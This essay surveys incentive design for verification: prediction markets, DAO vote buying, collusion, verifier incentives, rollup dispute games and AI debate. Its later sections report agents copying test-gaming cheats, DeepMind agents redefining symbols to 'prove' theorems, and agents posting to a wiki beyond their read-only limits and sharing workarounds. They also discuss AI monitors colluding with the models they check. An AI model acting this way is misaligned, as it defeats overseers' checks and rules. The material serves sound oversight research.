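Augur, a prediction market that launched on Ethereum in July 2018, let its reporters declare a badly worded question invalid. Its first version paid all outcomes of an invalid market equally, so a share in either side of a yes-or-no market paid 50 cents on the dollar. A trader who spotted a flaw in the wording could buy the unlikely side for 5 cents and collect 50 cents if the market was declared invalid. Some people wrote flawed questions on purpose. Augur's second version, released in July 2020, let people trade "invalid" as a separate outcome, so traders could avoid markets where its price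 was high.

From the start, the reporters could truthfully report that the question had no answer. But the payoff for that report gave traders a reason to create bad questions.

Kleros, an online court, draws a few jurors at random from those who have put up a stake, instead of putting every case to all its token holders. It pays jurors who vote with the majority and draws a larger jury if someone appeals. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* favours such designs because they make it more expensive to capture a jury and add cost only when a dispute continues.

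In one Kleros case, a landlord and tenant in Mexico had a dispute over unpaid rent. An arbitrator adopted the Kleros jurors' decision in a formal award, which a court in the state of Jalisco enforced in 2021. The jurors had a fairly clear question to answer, and both the arbitrator and the court could have rejected a bad decision. Polymarket's traders have no such protection when token holders vote.

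### Peer prediction with language models

Peer prediction rewards more than agreement with the majority. In the version that Qiu and colleagues built, a separate model, the predictor, estimates what one participant will say, reads a second participant's answer to the same question, and estimates again. The second participant scores well if its answer improved the prediction.

This removes one of the false equilibria in the rain example. If every participant always says "dry", the predictor's forecasts are already correct, so another "dry" doesn't improve them and nobody earns anything. But participants who consistently reported the reverse of the truth could still score well, because each false answer would help to predict the others. The peer-reward theorem of Bergemann and colleagues has a similar gap.

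Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction scores could make a dishonest model truthful again. They trained a model to deceive, then retrained it with the scores as the reward. The retraining restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost, even though the model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and the predictor had only 135 million and no special training for the task.

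They also compared peer prediction with the common practice of asking one AI model to judge another's answers. These judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. Peer prediction resisted deception better as the participants became larger relative to the predictor, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times larger.

This is some of the best evidence that a weak overseer can get honest answers from stronger models. The overseer only has to notice which answers carry information about the others, even if it doesn't understand the question well enough to answer it. The retraining was also a fair test of the score, because the model could have learned any behaviour that scored highly. But a model with 8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and a much more capable one might find ways to raise its score that this model did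 not.

The method also assumes that the truth is what the answers have in common. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share a mistake instead. Suppose most of them have read the same wrong date for an event. Before reading any answers, the predictor estimates a 30 percent chance that another model will give that date. It raises the estimate to 80 percent after reading an answer with the wrong date, and lowers it to 20 percent after reading one with the right date.

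If the score is the change in log probability and the other model gives the wrong date, the mistaken model scores about 0.98 and the correct one about −0.41. Training on that score would teach the correct model to give the wrong date too. This would happen even though the models did not collude and each gave its honest opinion, which is the most the incentive can elicit.

Detectives can learn from suspects' matching stories when the suspects couldn't rehearse together. Models trained on the same text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

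### When people are the final judges

Buterin's market of models relies on a human jury, which may not share the models' mistakes. The method therefore depends on how well people can judge the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures one difficult kind of judgement by asking which proposal experts preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best AI model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and about 50 percent for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

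People were therefore better judges than the models, but they would still disagree with the expert label on almost one pair in four. If a jury made errors at that rate, a model that learned to predict those errors would earn more than one that always chose the better proposal, because the latter would lose reward whenever the jury was wrong.

More jurors could help. If each matched the label 77 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of three would match it about 87 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 92 percent. But experts who trained in the same field and read the same papers may well make the same errors, which a larger jury would not remove. The labels in the test also come from experts, so a high score would show that judges agree with experts, even if the proposals they all preferred later failed.

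## Can collusion and bribery be kept out?

People or models may also give the same wrong answer because they have agreed to. Most proofs about incentive schemes don't cover this. They show that a scheme has an equilibrium, where no participant gains by changing strategy alone, but two participants may still both gain by changing strategy together.

*On Collusion* (Buterin, 2019) uses the example of Bihu, a Chinese platform that rewarded people with its own coin for writing posts. Buterin warned that people could vote for their own posts and bribe others for votes, which would direct the rewards to wealthy coin holders and cartels instead of good writers.

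### Dividing a fixed pot

Suppose three players share $90, and any two can outvote the third and divide the money as they like. The table adds dollar amounts to an example from Buterin's follow-up essay, *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal share | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| A and B join against C | $45 | $45 | $0 |
| C wins A over with a better offer | $60 | $0 | $30 |
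| B wins C over with a better offer | $0 | $30 | $60 |

Both members of each new pair do better than before, and this can go on forever because some pair can always improve on the current split. However the players divide the $90, at least one of them has some money. The other two therefore have less than $90 between them, so they can take the whole pot and share the difference.

This is called a majority game. If players can only act alone, every game with a finite number of strategies has at least one equilibrium, which gives a designer something to aim for. But some games, including this one, have no stable outcome when groups can make deals.

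A DAO's treasury is a pot of this kind, because the holders of most of the votes can award it to themselves. They can also share it fairly. DigixDAO's treasury held ether worth more than all of the DAO's tokens, and the members voted to dissolve the DAO and return the ether to all token holders. Feichtinger and colleagues don't count this as an attack, since nobody was left out.

The instability also threatens the conspirators. A and B can take everything from C, but neither can be sure the other won't accept C's next offer.

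### Why votes are cheap to buy

Selling a vote costs the seller very little. Suppose a DAO has 1,000 equal members and a proposal would take $1,000 from each of them. If a member thinks their vote has a 1 percent chance of deciding the result, supporting the proposal costs them $10 on average, so a bribe of $11 is enough. A briber could buy 501 votes for $5,511 and take $1 million.

Bribing more people than necessary can be cheaper. If a briber pays exactly four members of a seven-person committee that decides by majority, each of the four knows that refusing would defeat the proposal. If the briber pays six, each can expect the proposal to pass anyway and may as well take the money. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) found that the cheapest way to guarantee a result is to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority. The bribe Buterin described in 2015, which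 costs the briber nothing when it succeeds, also works by changing what voters expect of each other.

Spreading votes among more people is therefore a weaker defence than it seems. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its model, the risk of systemic bribery rises as a DAO becomes more decentralized. But if a few people hold most of the votes, a briber has to persuade only those few, and they may act together without a bribe.

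Many DAOs let token holders assign their votes to delegates, who may be especially cheap to bribe because they lose little if the tokens fall in price. But Feichtinger and colleagues point out that most delegates are publicly known, so they would risk their reputations and possibly criminal charges by taking a bribe.

### The takeover of Steem

Someone who holds other people's coins can vote with them without paying a bribe. Steem, a blockchain for social media, let coin holders elect the operators who produced its blocks. In February 2020 Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company that ran Steem's main website and owned a large share of the coins. The elected operators feared he would use those coins to take control, so they froze the coins. In March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex helped vote the operators out, using coins that their customers had deposited. Binance and Huobi withdrew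 their votes after an outcry.

An exchange that votes with its customers' coins doesn't own them, so most of the loss from a bad vote would fall on the customers. Similarly, when Beanstalk's attacker voted with borrowed money, the loss fell on others.

Steem's users could not win the vote, so they copied the blockchain, deleted most of the coins that had voted for the takeover, and moved to the copy, which they named Hive. *Coordination, Good and Bad* presents this as a way to punish the members of a coalition that has already won. It worked because a blockchain's records and software are easy to copy. Members of a DAO that holds ether couldn't copy its treasury this way, because the ether would stay with the original DAO.

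### Open markets for votes

Paladin Lending made renting votes an ordinary financial service. Token holders put their tokens into a pool, and a customer pays a fee to vote with those tokens for a limited time. The customer never receives the tokens, so Paladin doesn't ask for collateral. Feichtinger and colleagues found in 2024 that Paladin's pools were too small for an attack that relied on them alone.

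Vote buying has since become a large business. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) puts the market for votes in Curve, an exchange on Ethereum, at more than $250 million. Curve's votes decide which trading pools receive newly issued tokens, so projects pay voters to direct tokens to their own pools. Another market, LobbyFi, controlled 8 to 14 percent of the votes on major proposals at Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum.

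In April 2025 someone paid LobbyFi 5 ether, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in an election to an Arbitrum oversight committee, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The tokens behind those votes were worth about 650 times the payment, and the seat paid nearly $100,000 a year. The votes lifted the buyer's candidate into the top five of twelve, but the candidate lost because there were only three seats, as a participant noted in *DAO Discussion*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum.

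Later that year the security firm blockful bought votes for itself in the election for Arbitrum's Security Council, whose twelve members can make emergency changes to protect users' money. It apparently paid only 1.4 ether. In *Governance Security*, blockful called the purchase a stress test and said it would resign if elected. Delegates who still had votes left pushed it out of the top six, so it lost. Some people praised the test, while others accused blockful of creating an emergency so that it could be paid to study it.

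The test ended well because delegates knew about the purchase and had time to respond, which a hostile buyer might not allow. Blockful estimated that about 30 million tokens, worth $8.5 million, would guarantee a seat. Binance held more than 800 million tokens, so the danger seen at Steem remains.

Most of the delegates in the forum thread opposed banning LobbyFi, because sellers could move where nobody would see them. One group suggested capping the votes a single voter could give to one candidate, for example at 10 million. That cap would have cut the candidate's bought votes in the April election by almost half. But a seller could split its tokens among several accounts, each under the cap.

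Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) had already described a hidden version of such a market. In a Dark DAO, voters let a program inside secure hardware control their votes. The hardware can prove to the buyer that the program will vote as agreed, without revealing the sellers to anyone else, so other members can't respond as Arbitrum's delegates did.

In 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues knew of Dark DAO prototypes but of none in use. Breckenridge and colleagues still called Dark DAOs an emerging threat in 2025, and their examples of working vote markets, Curve's and LobbyFi, are both public. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none is in use, since a successful Dark DAO would be hard to detect. But buyers also have little reason to use secure hardware while they can rent votes openly and cheaply.

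### Why no fee auction resists every deal

Even a simple sale can be impossible to protect from collusion. Blockchain users bid for space in a block, and the miner who sells the space also decides which bids to include. Researchers wanted an auction with three properties:

- It is simple, so each user does best by bidding exactly what the space is worth to them.
- It is miner-proof, so the miner can't gain by adding fake bids or ignoring real ones.
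- It is collusion-proof, so the miner and the users can't all gain from a private deal.

*Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick, 2024) summarizes proofs that no auction can have all three. An auction can have any two of them. Suppose a block has one place, worth $10 to Ana and $6 to Ben.

| Rule | Which property it lacks |
|---|---|
| The highest bidder pays the miner their own bid | Simplicity. Ana should bid just above Ben, so she has to guess what he will bid. |
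| The highest bidder pays the miner the second-highest bid | Miner-proofness. The miner can add a fake bid of $9 and collect $9 from Ana instead of $6. |
| The place goes at random to someone willing to pay a fixed $5, which the network destroys | Collusion-proofness. If Ben is chosen, Ana can pay him $2 and the miner $1 to give her the place, and all three gain. |

A stricter definition also rules out deals between the miner and a single user. If the auction must be simple as well, the miner can't earn anything from it.

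These proofs assume that the people making a deal trust each other completely. Ferreira and colleagues show how much changes without that trust. Suppose the official price is $10, but the place is worth only $5 to a user. The miner could let this user pay $10 and secretly return $6. The miner would earn $4 from a sale that wouldn't otherwise happen, and the user would gain $1. But a user who values the place at $20 can pretend to value it at $5 and get the same refund, leaving the miner with $4 instead of $10.

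The miner could avoid this by secretly charging everyone $5, but might earn less that way. If three in four users value the place at $20 and the fourth values it at $5, the miner earns an average of $7.50 at the official price and only $5 at the discount. Ferreira and colleagues therefore count a deal as collusion only if nobody can exploit it by lying and it leaves each party better off on average. They prove that, under this definition, a fixed price in an auction with one place and one user can resist collusion and still earn the miner as much as any simple auction could.

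Distrust among the colluders thus protects the auction. Ferreira and colleagues note that this distrust may be missing when the miner is also a trader, since one person then fills both roles.

### Secret ballots

A briber who can't find out how people voted doesn't know whom to pay. National elections use secret ballots partly for this reason, and a project called MACI uses cryptography to stop online voters from proving how they voted, even if they want to. Most DAOs haven't adopted anything this strong. The voting site Snapshot can hide votes during a ballot but reveals them afterwards, so a briber can check them before paying.

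Breckenridge and colleagues tested how well secret ballots would work in DAOs. They took 3,844 proposals from 31 DAOs, ignored the published individual votes, and tried to reconstruct them from the totals and each voter's token balance. If the "no" side received 1,000 votes, for example, anyone with more than 1,000 tokens must have voted "yes". Token balances can also run to 18 decimal places, so often only one combination of voters adds up to the exact total.

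They identified at least one person's vote on 81 percent of the proposals and everyone's vote on 29 percent. They recovered every vote 90 percent of the time when 45 or fewer people had voted. Secret ballots work in national elections partly because each person's vote counts the same, so the total reveals little about how any one person voted.

A DAO could publish only the winner, but then members would not know the margin or the turnout. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the totals while still announcing the correct winner. In their model, this made bribery about four times as expensive when at least five voters would have to switch sides to change the result. The noise helped little when a few large holders dominated the vote, as they did on most proposals.

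Secrecy doesn't stop a Dark DAO either, because its hardware casts the vote and the buyer doesn't need to see the ballot. Secrecy can also hide vote buying. If Arbitrum's votes had been secret, its delegates might not have noticed that someone was buying them.

### Identity and separation

*Coordination, Good and Bad* recommends one vote per person instead of one vote per coin, so that an attacker must win over many more people. This requires verifying identities, because otherwise one person could pose as thousands. Verification would also make it harder to evade Arbitrum's proposed limit by splitting tokens among accounts.

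But a verified person can still sell a vote. Louis-Sidois and Musolff found that larger committees are cheaper to capture, and that open voting makes this worse, so a system that verifies identities also needs secret ballots. Being publicly known didn't stop blockful from buying votes, though its reputation gave delegates a reason to believe it meant no harm. The dangers of hidden identities are clearer. Wonderland, another DAO, discovered that its treasury manager was a convicted criminal who had concealed his name.

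Another defence is to divide power among people who would find it hard to conspire. The 2020 essay suggests separating them by role, place or even language. They may then fail to agree on how to share the gains, or one of them may expose the plan. Miners with most of Bitcoin's computing power could attack it together. The essay mentions a photograph of a conference panel whose members represented about 90 percent of that power. They could talk to one another, but no such attack is known to have followed. The essay attributes this to moral reluctance, the difficulty of bargaining, the risk of informers and everyone else's ability to leave.

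None of these reasons is part of Bitcoin's payoff rules, so an overseer who copied only the rules would not get this protection. Steem's history suggests how much protection outside the rules matters. The vote that was supposed to protect the network failed, and users saved their community because they were able to leave.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents often work in teams, where they can see which tricks have worked for others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the effect of this in 17 experiments involving 20,111 agents. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the plan for each was fixed before it began.

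Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw that a cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

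Catching a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

Vaid also ran 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, with none of it marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share who cheated reached only 12 percent. No agent cheated on the networks' second problem, so cheating didn't always carry over from one problem to the next.

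The agents imitated each other without agreeing to collude. They didn't bargain, and none earned more when a teammate cheated too. They saw a method that worked and, if it was marked as accepted, a sign that it was allowed. Stopping agents from sending messages would not prevent this as long as they could see each other's work. The defence would be to hide that work, or at least to remove rejected attempts at cheating from the record, which Vaid recommends testing.

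The results also depend heavily on the model. One OpenAI model accounted for about four fifths of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it was shown an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so an overseer can't assume that one company's models will always resist copying cheats.

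Agents have spread cheats outside these experiments too. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to prove mathematical theorems, and one agent found that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by changing what its symbols meant. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

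An incident in June 2026 came closer to collusion. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were supposed only to read the internet, but they found a way to post about 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that they asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. They were helping one another break the rules, but the reported messages don't show a bargain like the ones in the pot game.

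It is hard to say how much such messages corrupt agents that would otherwise have behaved well. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents probably wouldn't have found the message board they used unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat. But in Vaid's experiments, the agents received the record as part of their work.

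### What would make models independent?

Some proposals for overseeing AI use one model to monitor another and assume the two are independent. The UK AI Security Institute asks for a precise definition of this independence. It also warns that AI agents may be better than people at making binding promises, because one agent might show part of its code or reasoning to another. That would weaken the distrust that protects the auction in Ferreira and colleagues' example. If B could inspect A's code and see that A would never accept C's offer, A and B could safely split the $90.

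Models may not act independently even if they can't communicate. Suppose an overseer runs two copies of one model, one to do a task and the other to check it, and rewards both when the check passes. Each copy might expect the other to reason as it does, so one might submit bad work and the other approve it without exchanging a message. The institute notes that AI agents may coordinate in ways people don't expect, which would make their collusion harder to detect.

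The overseer also can't identify collusion from an answer alone. *Coordination, Good and Bad* makes this point with three sellers who would each charge between $5 and $10 if they acted alone, and between $8 and $13 if they fixed prices. A price of $8.75 fits either case. Similarly, two models that approve the same faulty work may have agreed to do so, copied each other or made the same mistake.

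## Does anyone have reason to check?

Voting and peer prediction compare answers because nobody can check them. Some work is easier to check, since anyone can rerun the program or read the proof. But checking takes time and money, and it often earns nothing when the work is correct.

### The verifier's dilemma

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*, a paper about blockchains that run programs. When a miner adds a block, other miners should rerun the block's transactions before building on it. They aren't paid for this, and rerunning a long program puts them behind in the race for the next block. If they skip the check, they risk building on an invalid block and losing the reward. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame the dilemma for a split in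 Bitcoin's chain on July 4, 2015, which briefly disrupted the whole network.

The standard model is the inspection game. A worker either does a job honestly or cheats, and a checker either checks the work or accepts it unread. Suppose a check costs $1 and catching a cheat pays $100. The table shows the checker's profit.

| | The worker is honest | The worker cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the work | −$1 | +$99 |
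| Accepts it unread | $0 | $0 |

If the worker cheats with probability *p*, a check earns 100*p* − 1 dollars on average, so checking loses money when *p* is below 1 percent. In general, it loses money when the cheating rate is below the cost of a check divided by the reward for a catch. The checker then stops checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. In equilibrium, the worker cheats 1 percent of the time, and the checker checks just often enough that the worker gains nothing by cheating more or less. If the worker's fine is larger, the checker checks less often, but the cheating rate stays at 1 percent unless the checker receives some of the fine.

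A reward of $10,000 would lower the cheating rate to 0.01 percent, but no finite reward would bring it to zero. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, sums up the argument: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) also concludes that no finite reward eliminates cheating when checkers report only "success" or "fail".

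Hiring more checkers may not help. *Flow* (2019), which describes a blockchain of that name, points out that each extra checker has the same reason to approve work without reading it. In the model in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023), the chance of failure is lowest with the smallest workable number of checkers. One likely reason is that each extra checker makes the others more tempted to leave the work to someone else.

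The same arithmetic applies to an AI model trained to review another model's work. If 1 percent of the work is faulty, a reviewer that approves everything is right 99 percent of the time, so careful reading adds little to its score. An overseer who would suffer from a missed fault has a stronger reason to check. If a missed fault would cost the overseer $1 million, a $1 check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds one in a million. But an overseer who can't understand the work has to delegate the checking, and the delegate then faces the same dilemma.

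### Truebit's planted errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected two simple remedies. If a system pays for every check, a checker can take the money and approve the work unread. If it pays only for errors found, checkers leave when they expect no errors. Their own system, Truebit, was designed to produce errors on purpose, in about one task in a thousand:

1. The solver, who does the computation, prepares a correct answer and a wrong one, and publishes a hash of each.
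2. The hash of the next block, combined with a secret number the solver chose earlier, determines whether this task gets a planted error. Only the solver can tell.
3. The solver submits the wrong answer if the task gets a planted error, and otherwise the correct one.
4. Anyone may challenge the answer. A checker who challenges a planted error wins a jackpot, and the solver then reveals the correct answer.

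The planted errors keep the error rate from falling below one in a thousand. A $1 check is therefore worthwhile if the jackpot is at least $1,000, even if nobody ever cheats.

Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that users would have to pay a tax of 500 to 5,000 percent of a task's cost, partly because the system needs several checkers per task to be safe. The jackpots also attract people who want the money without doing the work. The rules therefore halve each challenger's payment for every additional challenger who catches the same planted error. With a $1,000 jackpot, two challengers get $500 each and three get $250 each, so nobody gains by challenging under several names.

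But this rule also let an attacker challenge a planted error under a hundred names, reduce everyone's jackpot to almost nothing, and submit a false answer once the honest checkers had given up. Teutsch and Reitwießner replied that checkers should pick tasks at random and judge their income by the long-run average. With five checkers per task on average, the chance that a particular task goes unchecked is below 1 percent, assuming the attacker holds no more than a sixth of the checkers' deposits.

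Truebit's later history gives little evidence about whether planted errors work. By 2024 the company was promoting "transcripts", which Truebit (2024) describes as certificates recording what code ran, when, and with what inputs and results. In January 2026 attackers took 8,535 ether (about $26.6 million), and Truebit's token lost 99.9 percent of its value. According to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026), a researcher traced the loss to an old contract that sold new tokens too cheaply, a flaw unrelated to checking computations.

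Planted errors also have to look like real ones. Truebit's checkers saw only a hash, so they had to redo the computation to know whether the result was right. Convincing errors would be harder to plant in a research proposal, and a reviewer that learned to recognize the planted ones could ignore everything else.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A checker who finds an error still has to prove it to a referee that can't repeat the work. A dispute game makes this possible. Suppose two parties disagree about the result of a program that takes a trillion steps:

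1. Both put up deposits. They agree on the state of the computer at the start and disagree on its state at the end.
2. The party defending the result publishes a hash of the computer's state at the halfway point.
3. The challenger compares the hash with its own run. If the two differ, the first disagreement is in the first half. If they match, it is in the second half.
4. The parties repeat this with the half that contains the disagreement. After 40 rounds only one step is left, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion.
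5. The referee runs that step, and the loser forfeits its deposit. A party that misses a deadline also loses.

Doubling the length of the program adds only one round. The parties need fewer rounds if the defender publishes more checkpoints in each one. With 1,024 checkpoints per round, they need four rounds for a program of a trillion steps.

The honest party has run the program, so it knows the correct state at every checkpoint. It can always win if it responds in time, even against a cleverer opponent.

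### Arbitrum and Optimism

The most important dispute games protect optimistic rollups, networks that process transactions away from Ethereum and post the results there. Ethereum accepts a result unless someone challenges it within a set period, usually about a week. A thief who got a false result accepted could empty a rollup. The three largest, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism's OP Mainnet, together held more than $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025).

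No one is known to have stolen from Arbitrum or OP Mainnet by defeating an open dispute game, but outsiders have only recently been able to take part in these games. According to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization*, OP Mainnet had no such system before June 2024, so users had to trust its operators. Arbitrum let only approved validators take part until February 12, 2025. Real attempts at theft have been so rare that most public evidence about these games comes from audits and the designers' own analyses. This makes it hard to say how well the games would withstand a determined thief.

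In August 2024, two months after OP Mainnet opened its system, the Optimism Foundation went back to letting only a trusted party submit results because audits had found serious faults. Mofi, an engineer at OP Labs, described the findings of three teams of auditors in *Upgrade Proposal #10*. One flaw would have let an attacker defeat a correct result by submitting records that ran one block too far. Another could have given a program access to memory it shouldn't touch, so that the referee might have run the last step wrongly. Mofi said nobody had exploited the flaws and that the foundation could have cancelled any affected dispute. The system later reopened. These faults would have mattered even if every checker had been eager to challenge results, because the referee could have decided a dispute wrongly.

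Arbitrum kept its list of approved validators because of delay attacks. In its older game, someone defending a result had to face each challenger in turn. *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* explains that otherwise a dishonest challenger could protect a false result by losing on purpose. But facing them one at a time meant that an attacker willing to lose many deposits could delay a correct result. If each dispute took a week, ten challengers could delay withdrawals for ten weeks.

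Arbitrum's replacement, BoLD, runs disputes in parallel, and a single honest party can defend the correct result against everyone else. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* says this keeps disputes within a 6.4-day window. Because this limited delays, Arbitrum could let anyone take part in disputes, as The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025) reported.

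Few people can afford to take part, though. BoLD requires a stake of at least 3,600 ether, about $5.2 million at the December 2026 price. OP Mainnet requires only 0.08 ether, about $115, to submit a result. The required deposit then grows by about 9.5 percent with each move, so a dispute that reaches the last step ties up 691 ether, about $990,000, according to L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet*.

An honest party gets its deposit back after winning, but it must have enough money to cover the deposit until then. An attacker may therefore try to outspend the defenders in an exhaustion attack, so a single honest challenger may not be enough, as Donno (2024) explains in *Fraud proofs war*. High deposits make the attack more expensive, but they also exclude honest people with less money. Cartesi's *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, by a team building another rollup, argued that no design proposed so far, including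 the team's own, met its criteria.

### Who pays the watchers?

These games settle a dispute only if someone starts one. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that Arbitrum and Base let anyone check results but typically pay checkers nothing when the results are correct. One remedy is to pay people for proving that they ran the program, whether or not they found an error, but one operator can run it once and claim the payment under many names.

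Anchuri and colleagues calculated how many independent operators such payments can support. Let *c* be the cost of running the program and *d* the cost of claiming under each name. If the total reward doesn't fall as more names join, an equilibrium with one name per operator can include at most 1 + 2*d*/*c* operators. If an extra name costs as much as running the program, the limit is three. If it costs a tenth as much, the limit is 1.2, which allows only one operator. On Arbitrum, where claims cost $0.91 an hour, the limit was two. Making the proofs take more work raised the limit to 29, and a reward that shrinks when too many names join could support 30 operators without the extra work.

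The reward for catching a cheat can also go to the wrong person. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) shows that if only one challenger gets paid, a cheat about to be caught can challenge itself under another name and recover the reward. If the cheat also controls the order of challenges, an honest checker goes unpaid and loses what it spent on checking. If someone else controls the order and sells first place in line, challengers can use up the reward bidding for it.

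Paying every successful challenger works better. Suppose a cheat forfeits a $1,000 deposit and each of 20 challengers has spent $10. The challengers must receive at least 20 percent of the deposit to cover their costs. If the cheat's accomplices make up 40 percent of the challengers, and the designer wants the cheat's side to lose at least $700, the challengers' share can't exceed 75 percent. Any share between those limits meets both goals, and the system destroys the rest of the deposit. But these limits apply only after someone has cheated. In Lee and colleagues' model, a checker still loses money when everyone is honest.

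Another approach is to require whoever submits a result to prove it is correct. Base has published a specification for contracts that verify a cryptographic proof, or evidence from secure hardware, with each result. If the proof system is sound, nobody has to rerun the program. In 2017, Teutsch and Reitwießner considered such proofs too expensive for most uses.

### When the disputed work is a neural network

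A dispute game relies on two honest runs of a program giving exactly the same result, but honest runs of a neural network often don't. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, and even a tiny difference in the result produces a completely different hash. Two honest parties could therefore end up in a dispute that one of them must lose.

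*Verde*, by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), describes software that fixes the order of the arithmetic so that different chips produce identical results. The parties in a dispute find the first training step on which they disagree, and then the first operation within that step on which they disagree, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only that operation.

*TAO*, by Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), instead gives each operation a tolerance and treats only a larger difference as a sign of cheating. The referee can use a mathematical limit on rounding error, or a committee can vote using tolerances measured on real chips. The measured tolerances are 100 to 1,000 times tighter, but they depend on most of the committee being honest. In tests, every attempt to change a model's answer while staying within the tolerances failed. TAO slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.3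 percent.

Verde requires everyone to use its own software, while TAO works with the chips' usual software but needs a limit on how much error to accept as innocent. Both can verify that a company ran the model it promised, but not that the model's answer was true, which is the harder problem for an overseer.

### Debate as a dispute game

Debate applies a similar procedure to questions that no program can settle. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about smaller and smaller parts of an answer until a weaker judge can decide. The judge never sees most of the argument, but each debater must be able to defend all of it because the opponent can attack any part.

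In theory, debate between perfect debaters could let a judge who can only carry out quick checks settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems thought to be far too hard for that judge to solve alone. In a small experiment, the judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

Debate avoids part of the verifier's dilemma. A rollup relies on volunteers to challenge results, while a debate assigns every answer an opponent that is rewarded for winning. But the overseer has to run a second AI system for every answer, and the opponent will look for objections even when the answer is right, so the judge must recognize bad objections as well as bad answers.

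The 2018 theory could require the honest debater to do an exponential amount of computing, such as 2⁵⁰ steps (more than a quadrillion) for a problem of size 50. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, such as 50³ (125,000) for the same problem. Their guarantee holds even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many steps, and it covers computations that consult human judgement.

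A debate differs from a rollup mainly in its last step. A rollup's referee executes one machine instruction, which has a single correct result. A debate may end with a person deciding whether a paragraph fairly summarizes the evidence, and a skilled debater might choose the paragraph that person is most likely to misjudge.

A debate may also never reach the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but every step looks sound, so a random challenge would miss the error 999 times out of 1,000. This can't happen in a rollup, because a challenger can run the program and compare every state. An argument about the world has no list of correct intermediate answers to check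 against.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim. The estimator no longer has to find the error, because it can express doubt about many steps at once. A prover that doesn't know where the error is can't easily show which estimate is wrong.

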